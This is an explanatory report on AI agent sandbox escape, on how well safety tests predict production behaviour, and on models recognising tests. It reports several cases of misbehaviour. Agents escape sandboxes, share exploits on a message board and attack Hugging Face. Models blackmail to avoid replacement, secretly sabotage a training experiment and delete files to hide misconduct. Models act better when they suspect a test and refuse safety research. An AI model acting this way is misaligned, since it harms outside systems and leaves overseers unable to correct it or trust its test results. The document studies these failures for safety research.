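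The argument is weakest where it moves from "the guard is a model" to "this is the alignment problem again", because a guard has a narrower job than the agent. It needs no internet access or credentials of its own, and its owner can test it with planted examples. It can often read the agent's reasoning, and the ExploitGym agents discussed their plans openly in theirs and showed little interest in disguising it. Some guarding also needs no judgement. A fixed rule that sandboxes can't write to a shared service would have removed the message board without any model deciding whether a message was suspicious.

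Wardens will still miss things. Green also mentions that when GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the agents' transcripts, its analyses tended to favour the agents, which is a reason not to use a model closely related to the agent as its warden. A warden that shares the agent's blind spots adds less protection than its average score suggests.

The agent that obeyed "GO" supports the premise about obedience, but the agents that refused show that not all agents obey. Green also cites OpenAI research showing that models can pass on self-replicating prompt injections, although he knows of no case outside research. His main remedy is to teach models to distrust instructions, which he compares to the long struggle against spam. CoSAI recommends relying less on the model by tying each action to the person the agent acts for and letting permissions only shrink as one agent delegates to another. An obedient agent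 that received a malicious instruction could then lack the authority to carry it out.

The conduct side's case also assumes that capable agents will always have new flaws to find. Green himself had given a reason to doubt this a month earlier in *Everything is about to "go dark"*, where he predicted that AI would find and fix so many bugs that software would become "much too secure" for police and intelligence agencies to break into. If he is right, sandboxes may eventually get harder to escape even as agents improve. But attackers can use the same tools while the bugs are being fixed, and fixing bugs won't correct an overly broad allowlist or a host program that trusts the wrong file.

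### How much each approach can achieve

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a company runs N agents, a share q of them look for a way out, and each one that looks succeeds with probability s. The expected number of escapes is Nqs. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 1 − e^(−Nqs).

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 20,000 agents that all look for a way out, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The company should expect two escapes, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

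| Change | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 2 | 86% |
| A sandbox 100 times harder to escape | 0.02 | 2% |
| Only one agent in 100 looks for a way out | 0.02 | 2% |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.02% |

A better sandbox and better conduct are worth the same here, and having both is worth far more than having either alone. People disagree about which number a company can lower and keep low as models improve. Greater capability tends to raise s. Training can lower q or raise it, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) evaluated recent Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. It found that the models reached outside in a fifth to a third of tempting cases, and that simple measures cut this by up to 96%.

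The model is too optimistic in one respect. The ExploitGym agents told each other what they had found, so one agent's success made the next one's much more likely. Keeping agents from communicating therefore matters even if no message ever leaves the company.

Those who favour better engineering can answer Cotra that a sandbox only has to hold until somebody notices and stops the run, which at OpenAI could have happened six weeks before the attack. Engineers can also inspect and repair a boundary, while a model's good conduct is hard to verify. Even a model that can state the rules may break them, since agents at OpenAI recognised that the attack was wrong and then carried it out.

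What happened after the agents got out supports Cotra's side. OpenAI couldn't strengthen Hugging Face's defences, which also failed. A company can build extra layers around its own agents, but not around every other system on the internet. Once the last layer fails, outsiders are protected only by what the agent chooses to do. The agents that read the board and refused to join the attack did Hugging Face no harm.

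Developers can rely on that restraint only if they know how often their agents will show it. They have to learn this largely from tests, and an agent in an ordinary test is in a very different situation from one that has just found a way onto the open internet.

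## What would make behaviour in a test a good guide to behaviour in production?

Suppose a company tests a coding agent on 1,000 tasks in a sandbox, and in 20 of them the agent logs in with a password it had no permission to use. The test rate of this behaviour is 2%. The production rate is the share of the company's real tasks in which the agent will do the same, and nobody knows it in advance. Transfer is the degree to which the test rate predicts the production rate. It can be good for one behaviour and poor for another, even in the same test.

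### Three strengths of prediction

A test can support predictions of different strengths:

- Ranking: which of two models would behave worse in production if both did the same work.
- Direction: whether a behaviour will become more or less common after a change, such as a new model replacing an old one.
- Rate: how often the behaviour will happen.

Suppose an old model misuses passwords in 4% of test tasks and a new one in 2%. In production, the old model's rate is 0.4%, and the new one's would be 0.2% on the same work. Both test rates are ten times too high, but they rank the models correctly. However, people often give a better model longer and riskier jobs. If that raises the new model's production rate to 0.6%, misuse will have become more common when a company may have expected it to fall.

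A ranking is enough to choose between two models, but a company needs a rate to calculate its expected loss. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) score OpenAI's forecasts on both direction and rate. They consider accurate rates the most ambitious goal, since anyone who can predict rates can also predict direction.

Even the ranking of models by safety may differ between a test and production. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results in one format didn't predict the size of the gap. If a change of format affects models differently, it may also change which model is safer.

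### Six differences that can break the link

Each difference between a test and production can distort the result in either direction.

| Difference | How a test can look too safe | How a test can look too alarming |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tasks | The test has only small bug fixes, but in production people also ask the agent to delete unused servers | Many bugs in the test have no legitimate fix, which is rare in production |
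| Realism of the environment | The simulated login service always works, but the real one fails and the agent looks for another password | A set-up mistake locks the agent out of files it needs, so it looks for a way around |
| Safeguards | The test repository rejects an attempt to overwrite shared history, but the real one accepts it | The test runs without the automatic reviewer that would block the command in production |
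| Length of the work | The test stops after ten steps, but in production the agent loses an early instruction after several hours | The test stops while the agent has a check switched off for debugging, before it can switch it back on |
| Data at stake | The test project contains no password worth using | The agent wipes a database because it correctly judges it to be disposable |
| The model's belief | The agent recognises the test and follows rules it would otherwise bend | The agent decides the servers are fake and breaks into one it would otherwise leave alone |

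Test tasks can differ a lot from ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chat queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur couldn't check this because no large public collection of attacks exists.

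Simulated environments are often more orderly than production. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulated service that never fails removes a common trigger. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which presents a framework for generating simulated tests for agents, acknowledges that its simulations can't fully reproduce unreliable tools or ambiguous situations.

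The people or models running a test can also introduce problems that ordinary users wouldn't. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had one model play the user and the tools in simulated coding sessions with the agent being tested. They told this evaluator to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks objectionable. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's maths into a request to train models to solve homework problems instead of teaching, which the agents sometimes refused. Those refusals are weak evidence of how agents would respond to the original request.

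A test run with safeguards on should count what an agent attempts as well as the harm it causes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measures what an agent says, what it attempts and what effect it has, and warns that guardrails can prevent visible harm while the agent keeps trying. A company that counts only visible harm will underestimate the harm the same agent could do with weaker safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with its security filters off, so using the results as a forecast for customers whose filters are on would overestimate the harm.

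Longer work gives an agent more chances to fail. If each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 1% over ten steps and 10% over a hundred. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 12% with a single turn to 41% over the full length, and GPT-4o's rose from 5% to 22%. But the simulated user adapted its requests to the agent's replies. Without that adaptation, GPT-4o's rate was 11%, so length wasn't the only cause. Most developers don't deliberately push their agent towards unsafe actions, so these figures probably overstate the risk of long sessions in ordinary use.

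The hardest difference to remove between a test and production is the data at stake. Williams and colleagues note that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to forecast. Test environments therefore usually contain copied or invented data, where mistakes do little harm. Scoring can also hide how serious a mistake would be in production. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark that records only success or failure gives the same score to an agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes a Git branch, a separate line of work in a project.

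A model's suspicion that it is in a test doesn't always make the result misleading. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as fake-looking tool output, from suspicion caused by the task, such as an unusually sensitive request. The test can still be a fair guide if the same request would arouse the same suspicion in production. Agents can also mistake production for a test, which led one to delete a production database in July 2026.

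Several of these errors can occur at once and partly cancel out. A test with unusually tempting tasks might overstate bad behaviour, while signs that it is a test might lead the model to behave better than it would in production. The measured rate of bad behaviour could then match the production rate by luck, so one accurate forecast is weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

### What a clean test says about rare failures

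Even a test that matched production perfectly could miss a rare failure. Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the agent would get through all n runs without failing less than 5% of the time.

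Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and advised using it when n is above 30.

An agent that has no failures in 1,000 test runs could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. If it handles 100,000 tasks a day, that would be up to 300 failures a day.

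| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures per day at 100,000 tasks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 3% | Up to 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Up to 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a test with no failures can easily miss a rate that matters. An agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks, which here means 100 failures a day, would get through 1,000 test runs without a failure about 37% of the time. To bring the bound down to one failure a year, the company would need about 110 million runs without a failure.

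The runs also have to be independent, and they often aren't. A company might reach 1,000 runs by giving the agent 40 tasks 25 times each. If the agent handles a task safely once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 runs count as only about 294 independent runs. The bound rises to about 1%, or 1,000 failures a day. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result less informative.

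Kaur still rejects the conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless, because a clean test can be strong evidence about common failures. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, passing all 520 independent prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so a pass is strong evidence for that rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and barely helps to distinguish them.

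In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by estimating its probability of producing the bad behaviour, even when it is very small. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the number of prompts increases, so a small test can help forecast how likely the worst prompts in a much larger deployment are to produce the behaviour. The method still assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

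### Why a changed environment can void the bound

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. Suppose that in 5% of production tasks a login fails and the agent can find another password, which it uses in a fifth of those cases. The production failure rate is then 1%, or 1,000 failures a day. If the test contains no failed logins, the agent could pass a million runs, and the rule would give an upper bound of 0.0003%, more than 3,000 times lower than the production rate.

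A company can still keep a weaker bound if it knows enough about how test tasks differ from production tasks. Suppose no kind of task is more than five times as common in production as in the test, and the agent behaves the same way on each kind in both. Then the production rate is at most five times the test rate, so 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. If the test leaves out a kind of task that occurs in production, no multiplier is large enough. More generally, Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the two sets of conditions, a clean test places no upper limit on the production rate.

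### Adversarial and representative tests

A representative test includes each kind of task about as often as it occurs in production, so developers can use its failure rate to estimate the rate there. An adversarial test uses situations that researchers chose or built to provoke a failure. It can show that a failure is possible and help developers fix it, but it can't show how often the failure will happen in production.

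Suppose researchers leave an administrator's password in plain view, break the agent's normal login, and find that the agent uses the password in 20 of 100 runs. To turn that 20% into a production rate, a company must also know how often such situations arise in production. If they arise in one task in 10,000, the rate is 0.002%, or two failures a day at 100,000 tasks a day. If they arise in one task in 100, the rate is 0.2%, or 200 failures a day.

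*SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents with unreliable web pages, states that its attack success rate measures how susceptible an agent is in a controlled simulation and doesn't estimate how common failures are in deployment.

Deliberate attacks are harder to forecast because attackers create the dangerous situation themselves and repeat the attacks that work. For an agent that guards something valuable, an adversarial test may resemble production more closely than a sample of ordinary tasks does, but it doesn't show how many attackers there will be.

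A failed attack doesn't prove safety either. Jones and colleagues warn that researchers who search for the worst possible prompt may find one too rare to matter in practice, or miss a real weakness because they searched in the wrong place. The rule of three also requires independent attempts, so if an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial.

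### The case for trusting sandbox tests

The first premise is that the same model runs in the sandbox and in production. This is true if the company releases the exact version it tested, because the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to each input, don't change between the two. But the same weights guarantee similar behaviour only when the inputs are similar.

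The second premise is that the same tools and harness make the inputs similar. Souly and colleagues rebuilt Claude Code's tools for their simulation and asked models to tell simulated sessions from real ones. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models recognised simulated sessions much more easily when the scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research, partly because the stakes were unusually high. The premise therefore holds better for ordinary coding than for the situations that most worry safety researchers.

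Some behaviour from these tests also appeared in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused simulated safety research, and it refused two real requests from the institute's researchers. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that the refusals weren't just a product of the simulation.

The third premise is that sandbox tests are repeatable. Researchers can restore the same starting point, change one detail and see whether the agent behaves differently, which they can rarely do after a real accident. That makes sandbox tests very good for finding causes. But repeating an unrealistic test doesn't make it more representative of production, and only gives a more precise estimate of a rate that doesn't apply there.

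Sandbox tests also have an advantage over questionnaires and chat tests because they show what an agent does, not just what it says. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a valid test must give an agent real opportunities to misbehave and then observe what it does. *Mind the GAP* (2026) supports this with evidence that models can refuse a request in words while attempting it with a tool. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted the forbidden action in 79.3% of the cases where its text was safe, and a chat test would have missed all of these attempts.

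### The case against

Critics start from the well-supported premise that testers can't anticipate everything an agent will meet in production. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment tests and the real world, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that laboratory evaluations have difficulty predicting real-world risks. This limitation affects some predictions more than others, because a test that misses unusual failures can still measure how often an agent makes a common mistake.

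*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a model follows different policies in tests and in production, no finite amount of test behaviour can show whether it is safe or merely compliant while someone is watching. The logic is sound, but it applies only to a model that can tell tests from production and acts on the difference. The argument also casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because a model that misbehaves when it thinks someone is watching has still revealed a problem.

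A good score may come from something other than restraint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, describes a scenario in which an agent could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown interrupted its work. Several models got a good score of zero because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt them. Their scores don't show whether a model that noticed would copy itself. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the full record of each run, which can expose such cases.

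Researchers can check for some of these weaknesses by running the test on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test misses the misbehaviour, a clean result for another model is weak evidence that it behaves well. If the test catches the misbehaviour, it can detect that behaviour in at least one case, but the rate in the test may still differ from the rate in production. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also looks for results that stay stable when researchers vary the set-up, and for checks on whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

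*ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes closing the remaining gap in stages. Researchers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulation, then move selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications, and finally observe the agent doing limited real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

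## Do agents behave differently when they think they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it mentions being tested without being asked, and whether it acts differently as a result. Only a change in behaviour directly makes a test less reliable for predicting behaviour in production.

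### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A coding agent that finds an administrator's password in a test project may recognise that the project is invented and use the password anyway. It may write "this looks like a test" and carry on as if the project were real. Or it may recognise the test, write nothing about it and leave alone a password it would have used in production.

A simple formula shows when this matters. Let t be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and r the share of real tasks in which it does. Let s be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test, and u the rate when it doesn't. If the test matches production in every other way, then:

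test rate − production rate = (t − r)(s − u)

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 10% of real tasks, and misuses passwords 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% otherwise. It would then misuse passwords in 2.6% of test runs and 4.6% of real tasks. This gap disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if it behaves the same whether or not it is suspicious. More realistic tests reduce the difference in suspicion, and training a model to behave consistently reduces the difference in behaviour.

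### Early results from 2025

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on chats. Models could recognise many tests when asked, but the study didn't measure whether they behaved differently.

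Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, from the same year, looked at behaviour. In its best-known scenario, a model working for an invented company learns that it will be replaced and discovers an affair it could use for blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates don't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use, because the scenario left the models few options besides accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

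In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

The gap is large, but the researchers didn't control whether the model believed a given run was real. Thinking harder about the situation in some runs might have made the model both more suspicious and more restrained. To test whether awareness itself changes behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

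The blackmail test also became less useful over time because models recognised it as a test. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often said they were tests. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so, and didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency.

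### Experiments that changed a model's awareness

Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they report that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned being tested in their written reasoning. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

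Anthropic tried to change a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal representations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some directions in those numbers correspond to concepts. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present, which is called probing, or add or subtract it while the model runs, which is called steering.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers picked 14 directions in the model's internal state that seemed related to tests, fiction or fakery. They found one by comparing the model's state after a sentence about an AI being tested with its state after a sentence about an ordinary conversation. They then suppressed each direction in turn while the model worked through scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave.

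| Scenarios | How often the model normally mentioned a test | Normal rate of misbehaviour | Highest rate with awareness suppressed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but the model misbehaved with only some of them suppressed. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so simply disturbing the model probably wasn't the cause. The highest misbehaviour rate exaggerates the typical effect because it is the largest of 14 results. In the sabotage scenarios, the increase was one to a few runs out of 50, which could be chance.

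In one scenario, the model could delete files that exposed its own misconduct before a compliance scan found them. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed one of the directions, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the original refusal. But the altered model also skipped the reasoning it usually writes before misbehaving, so suppressing the direction may have impaired its judgement as well as its awareness.

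Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The steered model still misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot tests.

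A model can behave differently in tests without deliberately fooling its testers. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The reason makes little difference for predicting behaviour in production, because a reminder that appears only in tests won't help real users.

### Why silence doesn't show that a model is unaware

The easiest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested, but this misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

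*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models represented internally with what they wrote. The researchers started with 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal state after the evaluator prompt from its state after the user prompt, then averaged the differences to get a direction. They scored other prompts by how far the model's internal state lay along this direction.

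This score, taken at each model's best layer, separated real chats from the prompts of an honesty benchmark with an accuracy above 0.7, on the scale Needham and colleagues used. When the models answered 1,000 benchmark prompts three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The internal score also barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no better than with a random direction.

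A score of 0.7 is well short of perfect, and benchmark questions differ from real chats in style as well as purpose, so the direction may track something less specific than the idea of being tested. Steering suggests the direction is linked to that idea, because pushing a model towards the test-like side made it mention tests more often. Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether steering also made the model behave better.

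They also tracked two models through training. The distinction was already present before developers trained the models to act as assistants, and that training strengthened it. In the larger model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% to 6.1%. Developers therefore can't assume that awareness comes only from safety training, or that removing a few test-like examples would get rid of it.

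Counting how often a model voices awareness of being tested is still useful when the count is high. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion too often for the results to be reliable. A low count is harder to interpret, since it may mean the test is convincing or the model has stopped voicing its suspicion.

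### What later models show

Recent models still recognise many tests, though some mention it far more often than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 found noticeable awareness of being tested in about 6% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, a substantial increase, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" so far, but considers the trend worth watching.

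Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a more capable model, describes significant awareness of being tested, which the model didn't always voice. It also reports that awareness of being graded grew during training and was lower in deployment. For awareness of being graded, t in the formula is therefore larger than r, so any effect it has on behaviour will distort the tests.

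The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found that several Chinese models also recognised safety tests and changed their behaviour. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure of awareness.

The same model, Kimi K2.6, seemed much less suspicious of being tested in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set models to work on an invented research project at an AI company, where the team was about to run a training experiment that the model had objected to. Kimi K2.6 mentioned a possible test in at most 2 of 20 runs. A model's rate of test awareness therefore applies only to a particular test and way of measuring it.

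Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It mentioned a possible test in 12 runs, and it sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those and in 4 of the other 8. So voicing suspicion didn't stop the sabotage, but Lynch and colleagues rightly treat such small groups as weak evidence. They also noticed that the model with by far the most covert sabotage suspected a test most often.

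### Awareness can also make behaviour look worse

Most experiments so far suggest that awareness of being tested makes a model behave better. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that it can make a model behave worse. A model that recognises a safety experiment might misbehave because it has learned to give people what they seem to want, and safety researchers seem to want striking results.

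Models told in a prompt that they were in real use still classified the interaction as a test 15 to 55% of the time. Text written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical words and citations, raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points over ordinary writing. Models that reasoned before answering also classified the interaction as a test more often than versions that didn't.

This weakens any experiment that compares a "test" prompt with a "deployment" prompt and relies on the model believing both, because a model that misbehaves under the deployment prompt may still think it is in a test. It also suggests that r isn't zero in production, since a real user may write like a researcher or ask for something unusual. But a model that must choose between "test" and "real" may report suspicions it wouldn't otherwise have had.

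Evidence about why models behave differently when monitored is more limited. Baek and colleagues measured the internal features of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it processed responses from an earlier experiment on this behaviour. Features related to ratings were 75% stronger in the monitored condition, while features related to getting caught were 7% stronger. The absolute differences were small, and the researchers concluded that current methods can't distinguish approval-seeking from deliberate scheming.

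Their argument does show that a company can't correct for awareness by assuming every test result is too optimistic. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it said it was in a test. But if another model misbehaves more in tests because it thinks researchers want to see that, s is larger than u and the test will overstate its misbehaviour in production.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

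Souly and colleagues tried to separate suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. They had a model summarise the tasks from real Claude Code sessions at the UK AI Security Institute, then gave those tasks to an agent in their simulation. Because the real and simulated sessions covered the same kinds of work, any difference a model could detect between them had to come largely from the environment. The researchers also ran scenarios in which the agent had a chance to sabotage AI safety research.

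The researchers asked models to spot the test in two ways. In one, a model saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side and had to pick the simulated one. In the other, which Needham and colleagues had used earlier, the researchers loaded a transcript as if it were the model's own session and then asked whether it had been a test. On ordinary tasks, the best score was 62%, in the side-by-side comparison, where most models did worse than chance. Models usually recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests.

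The models mentioned a possible test much less often when they weren't asked about it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Mentioning a test didn't always mean a model believed it was in one, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real.

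The evaluator model, which played the user and the tools, could also rewind a conversation when the agent grew suspicious and try a different approach. Rewinding makes the final conversation more convincing, but it could also favour versions in which the agent's suspicion was harder to see. Souly and colleagues expected this effect to be minor.

The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged some cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. Models probably don't currently get such high-stakes tasks in real use, so nobody can directly check whether the same requests would make them equally suspicious there. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody would catch it.

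### How researchers make tests more realistic

Many safety tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools. The auditor's mistakes, such as making up a suspiciously convenient tool or an obviously fake result, can reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

One remedy is a realism filter, which scores each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite if the score is too low. Another is to supply the system prompts and tool definitions that real agents use. Souly and colleagues rebuilt much of Claude Code's set-up this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the resulting transcripts more realistic than Petri's original ones 74% of the time.

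In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the model inside the real harness. Their system, DISH, starts Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI and intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model. The model receives the product's real instructions, tool definitions and reminders, while the auditor still controls the scenario.

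Their other method, critique refinement, uses more computing time on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions, and a copy of the model under test criticises each one over two rounds, then picks the version that looks most like real use.

To measure the result, the researchers showed the tested model a test transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time. The table shows how often it chose the test before and after each method. The two columns use different scenarios.

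| Model | Critique refinement, general scenarios | Real harness, coding scenarios |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods helped, but every figure remained far below 50%. With the real harness, only the gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 chose the test only 9% of the time. With the realism filter, or with real prompts and tools but no harness, it chose the test at most 1% of the time.

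Unusual tasks explain only part of this gap. The researchers also started tests with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each test with the original. With either method alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the test over the original less than 20% of the time. In the UK institute's earlier study, models struggled to tell ordinary simulated tasks from real ones. The results may differ because newer models are better at spotting a fake environment, though the two studies also used different sessions and simulations.

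Critique refinement also shows how measuring only voiced awareness can mislead a developer. When the researchers added it to the real harness, Claude Opus 4.7's score for voiced awareness fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model could still usually pick out the test when they asked it to compare transcripts.

Greater realism also changed the measured behaviour. With critique refinement, concerning behaviour increased in both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but decreased in GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more willing to go along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unprompted steps, such as emailing a regulator. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to the scenarios becoming longer, subtler and more gradual. Because the models faced somewhat different problems, the results don't isolate the effect of awareness.

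The method also tends to pull the auditor away from the behaviour it was meant to test, especially when GPT-5.5 provides the criticism. Another drawback is that it gives a copy of the model under test some influence over the test. The researchers saw no sign that a copy used this influence to help the tested model, but they didn't investigate the possibility.

Tests that start from real sessions leave less for a model to invent. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared three kinds of test with real Claude Code sessions:

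- Tests derived from real sessions: internal probes couldn't tell them from the originals, but the model did better when asked to rate their realism.
- Invented scenarios with real tools in a sandbox: the model's own ratings couldn't tell them from real sessions.
- Fully simulated scenarios: both measures separated these from real sessions most easily.

Which of the first two is more convincing depends on the measure, but adding something real helps on both measures. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays production conversations, also brings test awareness close to the rate in real traffic. But Anthropic notes that some high-stakes situations may have no real session to start from.

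### Does awareness matter if the behaviour stays the same?

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't distort the result if it behaves the same without that suspicion, which is the case in the formula where s equals u. Some evidence suggests this happens. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested produced no financial crimes, and Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5.

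These results apply to particular models and scenarios. The temptations that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour show that a model can be consistent in one set of tests and inconsistent in another. A developer who wants to rely on consistency therefore has to show it for the specific behaviour and kind of task.

Good evidence would come from an experiment that changes the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task, tools and permissions the same. Telling the model that the situation is real may not change this awareness, so the researchers would check for a change using both internal measurements and the model's own judgement of whether it is being tested. They would then compare the agent's behaviour at each level of awareness, and repeat the experiment with other ways of changing awareness in case one method damages the model's reasoning.

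They should also include a model deliberately trained to behave well only in tests, to check that the experiment can detect such a difference.

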